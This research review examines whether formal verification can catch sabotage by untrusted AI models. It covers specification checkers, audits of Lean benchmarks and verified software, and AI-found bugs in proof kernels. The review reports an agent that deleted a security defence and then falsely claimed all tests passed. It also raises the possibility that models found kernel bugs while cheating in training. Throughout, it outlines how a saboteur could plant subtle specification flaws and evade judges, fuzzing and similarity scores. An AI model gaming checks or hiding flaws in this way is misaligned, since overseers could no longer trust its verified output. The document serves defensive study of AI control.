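The result was less certain for the 60 programs whose documentation and annotations were both weakened in the same way. With ten runs, no single check rejected more than 72% of them. Each program failed at least one check, but if the checks' errors had been independent, three or four of the 60 would have passed them all. In another set of 60, a weakened program might well pass every check.

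The errors were adapted to Dafny but not to Clover. Nobody revised a rejected program until it passed, or looked for the kind of clause that GPT-4 tends to forget. If the model that checks the annotations would leave out the same clause as the attacker, the two versions will agree. GPT-4 is also old, and textbook programs are easy, so the 0% and the 13% are weak evidence about current models on real software.

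Two of Clover's creators later worked on a stricter test, described in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program for each of 342 specifications in Lean. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove that it violated the specification on some input. Of the 684 programs, the models proved 66 correct and none incorrect. Another 316 passed the tests but remained undecided.

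Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the zero could mean either that the undecided programs were correct or that the models could not find the bad inputs and prove that they were bad. Mixing in some programs with known counterexamples would have helped to distinguish these explanations by showing how often the models found the counterexamples.

### Running specifications against competitors' attacks

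*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests each specification on concrete cases, so it doesn't need a reference specification. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The model reads each problem and writes a precondition and postcondition in Verus, a verifier for Rust. It can run the verifier and revise its draft in an environment also called Verus-SpecGym.

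Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer cannot normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles them into Rust. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove whether the specification accepts a case. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, the evaluator runs the compiled version. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid input and correct output in the test set and rejects every invalid input and wrong output.

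On Codeforces, after a program has passed the official tests, other competitors can try to break it with their own input, which the site calls a *hack*. When a hack succeeds, the program's wrong output is valuable for testing specifications because it is a realistic mistake that a good specification should reject.

A program that finds the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 should return position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain 20 will also accept position 3. GPT-5.3-Codex made a similar mistake on a real contest problem that asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

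Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better. The failures weren't simply due to hard problems. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a bad specification for 187 problems where the researchers could also test its code, and it solved 153 of those in Python.

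GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the evaluator had tested only whether specifications accept what they should. So for almost 19% of the problems, its specification accepted everything correct in the test set but also something incorrect. As with the SWE-Proof tasks, a saboteur's specifications could be mistaken for the model's ordinary work.

The researchers then had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 failed at least one test, and the judge approved 49 of these. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. In control-evaluation terms, the judge had a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. Some of the 26 may have real defects that the tests missed, in which case the false-alarm rate is lower.

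These errors were unintentional, so they were not tailored to the judge. The same model made and judged them, so it may have repeated some of its own misunderstandings. It is hard to say whether a different model would do better against deliberate flaws, which a capable attacker would make less obvious.

The tests were not tailored to the specifications either, because competitors had written the hacks to break one another's programs. They work well as a hidden answer key for evaluators, but they would work less well as a defence that an attacker can study, since a model with access to the cases could get them right and weaken the specification elsewhere. Few verification projects can draw on people who have already attacked other solutions to the same problem.

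### Proving that a task contradicts itself

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) trust the task description and look for tampering in the tests. They are concerned that a coding agent whose tests contradict its instructions will often cheat to make the tests pass. In one example, an agent deleted a security defence that the task had told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. SpecGuard tries to prove that the tests contradict the task description before the agent starts.

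The system uses one model in three roles. In the first, the model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean without judging them. In the third, it works out which input to the specification corresponds to each test. Lean's kernel then checks a proof that the specification fails at least one of the tests.

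In one task, the web framework Django must print years with four digits, so year 1 becomes "0001". The researchers changed the test's expected output to "001". SpecGuard's specification pads every year to four digits, so it gives "0001", and Lean confirms that this differs from the expected output.

They made one such change in each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real Python issues, and measured false alarms on the unaltered versions. All figures in the table are percentages. "Detected" includes "proved" cases, and a conflict counts as missed only if the system declared that there was none.

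| Detector | Detected | Proved in Lean | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, majority of five votes | 60.2 | – | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

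Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard misses about a fifth as many conflicts as the judge, 8.1% against 39.8%. This advantage depends on how defenders treat inconclusive cases. If they let these through, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol stops 57.0% of the altered tasks, while the same model used as a judge stops 60.2% with fewer false alarms. If they hold these back, SpecGuard stops about 92% of the altered tasks but also holds back about 24% of honest ones. That may be acceptable when people can review the held tasks. SpecGuard is also cheaper, at $0.26 per task against $0.84 for the judge.

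Some inconclusive verdicts are correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned, so a faithful specification could not settle it. Giving SpecGuard the original test alongside the altered one raised detection by 17 to 25 percentage points, but a defender who had the original would have little need for SpecGuard.

A Lean proof usually makes a detection more trustworthy, but someone still needs to read the proof. One of the researchers examined 60 of the proved conflicts and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one spurious case, the program connecting the specification to the test always returned "fail", regardless of what the test required. Lean accepted the proof and would have accepted it for any test. The conflict was real, so the verdict was correct by luck. In a separate audit of 99 wrong verdicts, most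 of the errors were in the connection between specification and test, and none were in Lean's proof checking.

A fixed procedure produced the alterations and did not adapt them to SpecGuard. An attacker could do better with little knowledge of SpecGuard. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 72% of conflicts in code that depended only on its explicit inputs, but only 31% in the 28 tasks that depended on prepared test data. An attacker who chose tasks that depend on prepared test data would more than halve the detection rate.

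Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that had occurred naturally in public repositories. SpecGuard found nine (41%), cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. That detection rate is lower than the 57% for planted conflicts, but 22 cases are too few to establish that real conflicts are harder to find.

A verification pipeline could also have a second model write a specification from the trusted requirement and compare it with the untrusted specification. There is some evidence that this would work on small problems. In a separate test, SpecGuard's first stage wrote specifications for 187 short programming tasks, and Lean proved 180 of the specifications equivalent to human-written ones. Clover's most effective check used the same comparison. The second model must not be the untrusted model, which could leave the same clause out of both specifications.

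### Planted errors in mathematical statements

In formal mathematics, too, a Lean theorem may differ from the sentence it is supposed to express. *FormalRx* (2026) creates examples with known errors by giving a model an informal statement, its Lean version and a list of error types. The model returns one altered version for each type that applies. A model acting as a judge then compares each altered version with the original to confirm its error type.

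This produces many labelled examples with little effort, but the errors are those a model produces when given a list. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) distinguishes such benchmarks from those that use errors found in existing work, and belongs to the second group, with 197 cases from 18 Lean projects. Errors found in existing work are more realistic examples of honest mistakes, but neither kind was written to fool a particular reviewer.

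Detectors can do well on one benchmark and worse on another. *CriticLean* (2025) introduced models trained to criticise Lean statements, along with a benchmark for them. *MathAtlas* (2026) tested two of these critics. The larger one was 86% accurate on CriticLean's benchmark, but 80% and 75% accurate on the two parts of a new one. The smaller one fell from 84% to 68% and 56%. Accuracy combines missed errors with false alarms. A critic that approved everything would be 50% accurate on a set where half the statements are flawed, but it would catch no sabotage, so a control evaluation has to report the two error rates separately.

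*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the critic with mechanical checks, including a numerical test and a search for vacuous statements, and reports how many of their flags were false:

| Dataset | Statements flagged by any check | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 208 | 19 (9%) |
| Beyond Compilation | 195 | 35 (18%) |
| RLM25 | 373 | 149 (40%) |

These percentages are shares of the flags, not of the sound statements, so they show how much of a reviewer's time the checks would waste but are not false-alarm rates in the sense used above. The vacuity check was the noisiest, with 21 false alarms among 39 flags. However, only this check found one statement whose assumptions contradicted each other, so the wasted time may be worth it for attacks of that kind. Language models used as auditors have the same weakness. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that two of them caught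 most errors in Lean statements but raised many false alarms.

People cannot be relied on to catch flawed specifications that other checks miss. *STL* (2023) asked participants to decide whether formal specifications were valid, with equal numbers of valid and invalid ones. On average they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right when a specification was invalid because it allowed an outcome it should have excluded, which is the kind of flaw a saboteur would plant. Not all the participants were experts, and a professional reviewer with more time should do better.

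Combining human review with proof helps find specification errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 formalised programming problems and a separate attempt to prove theorems about them. Together the two methods found specification errors in 14 problems, but only three of those problems were identified by both. Nobody had planted these errors, so there may be others that both methods missed.

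### Attacks that respond to the specification

In a few experiments, a model studies a particular specification and tries to defeat it. *VeriScale* (2026) uses a stronger model as a red team to write wrong programs that satisfy another model's specification. If the red team fails, the system removes clauses from the correct specification until it has a flaw to exploit. The wrong programs then supply test cases that are much harder to reject than arbitrary wrong answers.

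SWE-Proof uses a similar audit, in which a model looks for a wrong program that verifies. Ma and colleagues report two successes in 2,997 attempts against their reference specifications. Many of the specifications that models wrote for these tasks failed the same audit, including almost two thirds of one set, so the low number is not just due to a weak attacker.

*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) tests models on Verus specifications that the researchers deliberately weakened. A model must find a short Rust expression that verifies but does the wrong thing, and the verifier can check only the first of these conditions. However, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that the specification has been weakened and give it examples of wrong programs. Success therefore shows that a model can find a flaw when told that one exists, which is easier than noticing one among sound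 specifications. The set also contains no sound specifications, so the experiment can't measure false alarms.

In all three experiments, the adaptive party attacks the specification on the defenders' behalf. None tests whether a saboteur can write a specification that survives such attacks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, describes adversarial evaluation of verification systems as "systematically absent from the literature". Philipp's red-team test has appeared since, but it used a fixed catalogue of flaws.

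Verus-SpecBench already has most of what the missing experiment needs. A red-team model could write specifications for the benchmark's problems and resubmit them until a judge approved them, while the competitors' hacks stayed hidden. Any approved specification that later accepted a wrong answer would be a successful attack, and honest specifications for the same problems would give the false-alarm rate. The judge caught 74% of honest mistakes, and this experiment would measure how far that figure falls when the author is trying to get a flawed specification approved.

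## Audits of finished formal benchmarks and verified software

Auditors have also looked for faults in formal work already published as sound. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted these faults, so auditors have no complete list to check their findings against and cannot calculate a detection rate. The audits do show which honest mistakes get past ordinary review and which parts of a verified system tend to contain them.

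### Five Lean benchmarks

A Lean benchmark tests AI provers on problems written both in ordinary language and as Lean statements. A prover scores when Lean's kernel accepts its proof of the Lean statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F (olympiad problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises), CombiBench (combinatorics), and the mixed collections FormalMath and ProverBench. With their ports, forks and corrected re-releases, these benchmarks total 13 variants and 10,318 problems.

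The researchers wrote 12 automatic checkers, about half of which look for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. In Lean, 2 / 0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. One problem is to find the day t on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, but the Lean version uses natural numbers, so at t = 2 it computes 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180. For a subtraction a − b, a checker tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is no larger than a, and reports a finding only if the proof fails.

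The checkers produced 4,833 findings. A machine can certify the fault in 398 of them (399 in the paper's running text), for instance by giving a counterexample or deriving a contradiction from the assumptions.

Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several variants and trigger several checkers, and most findings are only warnings about an operation that might go wrong. In one port of miniF2F, certified faults fell from 13 to 6 between an early version and one with later corrections, while total findings rose from 79 to 135. Even a certified finding is not necessarily a false or vacuous statement. Of the findings, 199 are axioms, all in ProverBench. An axiom in a benchmark file is dangerous because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it can still be true, as is the paper's example that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than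 −1.

To filter out false warnings, the researchers asked language models whether the theorem already excluded the bad value in a way the checker had missed. They tested this on 55 ProverBench warnings that they had labelled by hand, 42 of which were real. GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed seven of the 42. On all of ProverBench, it cut the warnings from 427 to 277. The researchers report that it kept every known real warning, which is hard to reconcile with the seven it dismissed in the smaller test.

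### Missing hypotheses and vacuous statements

One CombiBench problem gives 997 points in a plane, marks the midpoint of every pair in red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. CombiBench's maintainers later added that requirement.

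The paper's main example of a missing hypothesis is less convincing. A ProofNet exercise takes a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V and asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and the researchers say that the theorem needs it. But given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematics library uses, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise, which shows that careful auditors who know the subject can still raise false alarms.

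Omissions like these do not always make a statement weaker and easier to prove, although *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes them that way. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, and if the theorem becomes false, no sound kernel will accept a proof of it, so a saboteur gains nothing. Leaving something out of the conclusion is more useful to a saboteur. Another ProofNet exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version does not require p to be prime, so a prover can get a valid proof with the trivial choice p = 1, without doing the exercise.

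An older CombiBench statement was vacuous. The problem is about an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. To say that N is minimal, the Lean version assumes that no N′ smaller than N is a period. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. N′ ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and N is at least 3, so the assumption covers N′ = 0.
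2. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word.
3. The assumption therefore says that 0 is not a period when it is, and anything follows from a contradiction.

A model wrote a short proof along these lines, and the kernel correctly accepted it. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement. A reviewer could easily read the original as a faithful translation, because mathematicians do not usually count 0 as a period.

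*Beyond LLM Judge* reports a similar case from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The Lean version of formula 7.13.5 assumed that a list of the zeros of the Fresnel integrals was complete and in a certain order, two assumptions that contradicted each other. The statement had passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into English. Only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction, and the researchers then built an automatic test for this kind of fault. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. An attacker who knew about this test could probably evade it by starting the proof with a step that depends on the form of the conclusion.

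### Language models as auditors

Automatic checkers cannot determine whether a formal statement matches the problem in ordinary language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested language models on this task, using 92 problems whose errors were already known from community reports and later corrections. Each model answered six yes-or-no questions per problem, one for each type of error, for a total of 552 answers per model.

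| Auditor | Real errors flagged | Flags that were right | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 87% | 30% | 68.1% | $13.71 |
| Gemini Flash with extended reasoning | 85% | 30% | 65.2% | $8.38 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 91% | 24% | 54.6% | $6.86 |
| Gemini Flash | 80% | 28% | 64.3% | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 23% | 51.5% | $3.49 |
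| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 20% | 39.1% | $2.03 |

The table implies high false-alarm rates, even though the first column looks good. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to about a third of the questions where the right answer was "no", and GPT-5.2 to about half. An auditor that never flagged anything would have been about 85% accurate, better than any model in the table. Each problem comes with six questions, so if each question raised a false alarm one time in three, independently of the others, only 9% of sound statements would pass all six. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at telling sound statements from flawed ones.

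The models also did badly on *formalization errors*, the type that a saboteur would most like to use, which includes contradictory assumptions and missing parts of the conclusion. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.18 on these errors, compared with 0.57 on wrong definitions and 0.51 on missing or extra conditions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.15, 0.54 and 0.48 on the same three types. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the first two columns of the table.

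### Corrections and prover scores

Benchmark faults can raise or lower a prover's score. In one experiment, unprovable problems lowered it. Researchers took 20 problems whose Lean statements were certifiably unprovable, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

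Statements that are too weak, by contrast, raise pass rates. The provers tested had lower pass rates on the repaired statements in ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet. A benchmark can contain both faults that raise scores and faults that lower them, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that its statements are right.

The 20 originals also served as canary statements, which are known falsehoods that evaluators can use to test a checker. False statements of this kind make good canaries because somebody once believed them. The provers got no proof of the 20 accepted, so this small test gave no sign of a broken checker.

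*ProofGate* audits released proofs as well as statements. It has four checks:

- It asks the kernel which axioms each proof depends on.
- It scans the proof for forbidden commands.
- It tries to refute the statement by proving its negation or finding a counterexample.
- It scores how well the Lean statement matches the informal problem.

Its developers examined 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing step, and none depended on an axiom beyond Lean's usual ones and those for trusting the compiler. Eleven of Kimina's proofs used native evaluation, so they fail a stricter standard that rules out trusting the compiler. The developers could not audit a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as its miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of proofs. The accompanying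 paper does not state this explicitly.

The matching score flagged 15.2% of the miniF2F test statements that DeepSeek's proofs addressed. Human experts in an earlier project, ReForm, had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this, but the experts and the score may have flagged different statements. The score comes from SBERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Dropping one condition from a long statement changes the text very little, so a saboteur could probably evade the score easily.

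### Where verified software fails

In April 2026, To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an audit of lean-zip, the AI-written compression library whose main theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation because the auditing agent might give up early if it knew the code came with proofs. A Claude agent then attacked the remaining code, mainly by *fuzzing*, running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers made 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in the original zlib.

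It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found two other faults. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which has no theorems. The stated size of the data in a 156-byte file can be several exabytes. The program tries to reserve that much memory without comparing the stated size with the size of the file, then crashes.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program then tries to read n bytes into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) lists a fix that turns the overflow into an out-of-memory error.

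The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs may not be the only reason for it, since Lean already prevents many memory errors. Fuzzing for crashes also cannot show whether the theorems are strong enough. For example, a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the main theorem and never crash, but they would not compress anything.

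Studies from before AI models wrote proofs found faults in much the same places. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of code review and testing, but none were in the implementation of the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other. They also counted 12 protocol bugs in one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, but warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems are much larger and have many users.

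Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first. In another of the eleven, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proofs did not rule this out because they did not cover memory use.

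Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The servers did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the program still verified. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the intended property differently. In Chapar, a test only confirmed something the program had already checked, so the test could never fail.

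The last three bugs were in the verification tools, outside the part that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. If the prover crashed, that message still reported no errors, and the tool passed any program, including one that asserted "false". The prover did crash, because the distribution mistakenly combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

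Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like its input. Six of the bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code were in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Two others arose because its description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught those two. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, while every other compiler tested had some there.

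| Audit | Specification | Unverified surroundings | Runtime or verification tools | Verified core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip, in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! | Not tested | 1 | 1 | No memory errors |
| Three distributed systems, in Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 11 | 3 | No protocol bugs |
| CompCert's wrong-code bugs, in Yang and colleagues | 2 | 6 | None reported | None |

### From honest faults to chosen ones

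A red team can copy these faults. A condition missing from a conclusion, a minimality claim that includes 0, or a build script that overlooks a crash would look like an ordinary mistake. A red team could also exploit Lean's default handling of undeclared names. Lean can silently add a hidden parameter instead of reporting an error, so a mistyped variable becomes a new variable and the file still compiles. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends turning this feature off in benchmarks, and the same advice applies to specifications from an untrusted model.

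The corrected benchmarks also provide flawed and repaired versions of the same statements. Auditors should flag the flawed version and accept the repaired one, so evaluators can measure detection and false alarms on the same material. This would give a baseline for honest errors. Because both versions are public, an AI auditor may already have seen the correction, so it would be better to rewrite the problems first.

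This baseline probably overstates how well the auditors would do against sabotage, because a catalogue of known faults contains only those that somebody found. Many of them were found because a false statement could not be proved and someone investigated why. A saboteur would avoid this by choosing a statement that is easy to prove.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that honest faults rarely get through a verified component because the programmer must make a mistake in the code, and the specification or the verifier must have a fault that hides exactly that mistake. If an honest team gets a property wrong in the code 5% of the time and independently leaves it out of the specification 5% of the time, both happen only 0.25% of the time. A model that writes both the code and the specification can make the faults match deliberately.

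Finding a code change that exploits a gap in a specification can be slow, even for someone who knows where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a mutation-testing tool and ran it on three IronFleet functions relevant to exactly-once execution, which the specification did not require. The tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts on the three functions to disable the exactly-once feature without failing verification.

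Random testing has a similar limit. An attacker could make a program misbehave only when its input contains a secret 64-bit value, and store that value scrambled so that nobody can read it in the code. If each of lean-zip's 105.8 million test runs had tried one such value at random, the chance that at least one run hit the right value would have been about 1 in 174 billion.

Yang and colleagues tested compilers by comparing their outputs on the same programs. This method works because independent teams make different mistakes, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. If a single untrusted model wrote all the compilers, it could defeat the comparison by putting the same fault in each.

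## Deliberate searches for bugs in proof checkers

Comparing independently written programs is also a standard defence against a faulty proof checker. The user runs the same proof through several kernels and trusts it only if all of them accept it. During 2026, people and AI models attacked these kernels, usually by looking for a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement. Success is easy to score because nobody has to interpret a requirement.

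### A search with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers, with tips from experts about where to look. He reported seven in Rocq (formerly Coq), two in nanoda (Chris Bailey's Rust version of the Lean kernel), and one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean). He reported none in Lean's official kernel.

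Stérin warns that the effort and the tips differed between systems, so the bug counts do not rank them. Seven bugs in Rocq may mean that its kernel is weaker or that its experts gave better tips. The counts are also not detection or success rates, because nobody knows how many bugs there were to find.

The March search found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but it may have missed one. VulnCheck's advisory on a kernel bug that came to light in July, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as vulnerable. If the advisory is right, the bug was already there during the search.

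Before evaluators trust a search that finds no bugs, they could remove one check from a private copy of a proof checker's kernel and see whether the model finds the gap. An old release with a known bug would take less work to prepare, but the model may have read about the fix.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century.

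On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the marker for a missing step. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

Kumar does not seem to have wanted people to accept the result. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he used the bug "cheekily" to launch his company, which uses a different checker, and everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The case is therefore good evidence about the kernels but poor evidence about whether reviewers would catch an attacker who tried to hide the trick.

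The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees, and this type is nested because "tree" appears inside "list". *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily converts such a definition into a simpler form. The conversion dropped some of the definition's arguments, and the kernel never checked them. The developers call this an error in the program, not in the logic that Lean implements.

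nanoda did check those arguments. Its own bug was in projections, the expressions that pick one field out of a record, where it failed to check which type of record an expression named. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's fix came a week before the report of the Lean bug. The false proof used both faults. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, it put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

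How the model came to combine the two is unclear. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that Kumar cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. If the model did read the report, the attack needed less skill, but defenders would still be at risk, because an attacker can learn from every published fix how to fool users who have not yet updated.

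VulnCheck rates the bug's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10. It counts the damage to Lean's own results as serious but assumes no damage to any other system. That assumption doesn't suit a verification pipeline, where the harm comes when somebody installs software because Lean accepted a proof about it.

### What Lean's developers and Lawrence Paulson concluded

The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. In the release notes of 28 July 2026, Lean's developers promised more hardening, more testing and more independent checkers. But Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting kernel bugs (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

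Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that the trouble lies in the design of systems like Lean. He thinks they put too much in the kernel, including the machinery for inductive types and recursive functions, though he acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has about 500 lines, while Freer and Subramanian put Lean's at roughly 8,000. HOL Light builds recursive functions outside the kernel by ordinary proof. If that code has a bug, the proof fails, but no false theorem results.

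Paulson's argument is persuasive on the bug itself, because nested inductive types are the sort of feature he would move out of the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on the project of that name, had already reported that soundness bugs entered when Lean 4's developers extended the kernel for speed. The three extensions it named were arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, and all three were involved in the bugs of July and August 2026.

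Lean's kernel, however, evaluates recursive functions while it checks a proof, which is faster than doing so by small logical steps. Lean also stores each proof as an object that another program can recheck. Paulson associates such objects with large kernels, but nanoda can't recheck proofs without them. HOL Light normally keeps only the theorem, so its users depend more on its one small kernel being correct.

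### Which bugs survive export

Lean's developers divide kernel bugs by whether they affect comparator, a tool that checks an untrusted proof against a trusted statement. *Metaprograms*, programs inside a Lean proof that run while Lean builds it, can interfere directly with the kernel if they run in the same process. Comparator's sandbox prevents this because the file it exports to a fresh kernel contains only definitions, statements and proofs, with no code for the receiving computer to run.

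A bug of the milder kind became known on 22 July, three days before the Collatz disproof. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A hostile metaprogram could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was immune, and Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 point out that such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to cheat, so the bug gave attackers nothing new.

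The Collatz bug also needed a metaprogram, since Lean's ordinary input language rejects the malformed definition. Once the metaprogram had created the definition, the exported file carried it to the fresh kernel, which also wrongly accepted it. The proof therefore passed even though the sandbox worked. This matters beyond software because Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalisation relies on comparator to decide which solutions count.

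Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with 12 changes to the kernel. Lean's August 2026 notes on that version sort them as follows:

- Two fixed soundness bugs that affected comparator. One was the Collatz bug. The other was in the kernel's handling of universe levels, the labels that keep types from containing themselves.
- Three fixed soundness bugs that did not affect comparator, including Hulin's. A fourth change fixed a possible bug of the same kind.
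- Six were precautions or repairs with no known way to prove anything false.

Most of the known soundness bugs in this batch could not get past comparator. This is a good reason to use it, though an attacker needs only one bug that can get past it.

The next release, on 21 August, fixed more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one in the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons, found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used it to produce two different false proofs. Selsam also submitted an exploit that the internal models had generated for a bug in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of the bugs while cheating in training, not in a deliberate search.

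Other faults were outside the kernel's logic. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object, and the 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could turn the resulting memory corruption into a proof of `False`. Lean also relied on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and Lean's portable Linux releases included an old version of GMP with known bugs.

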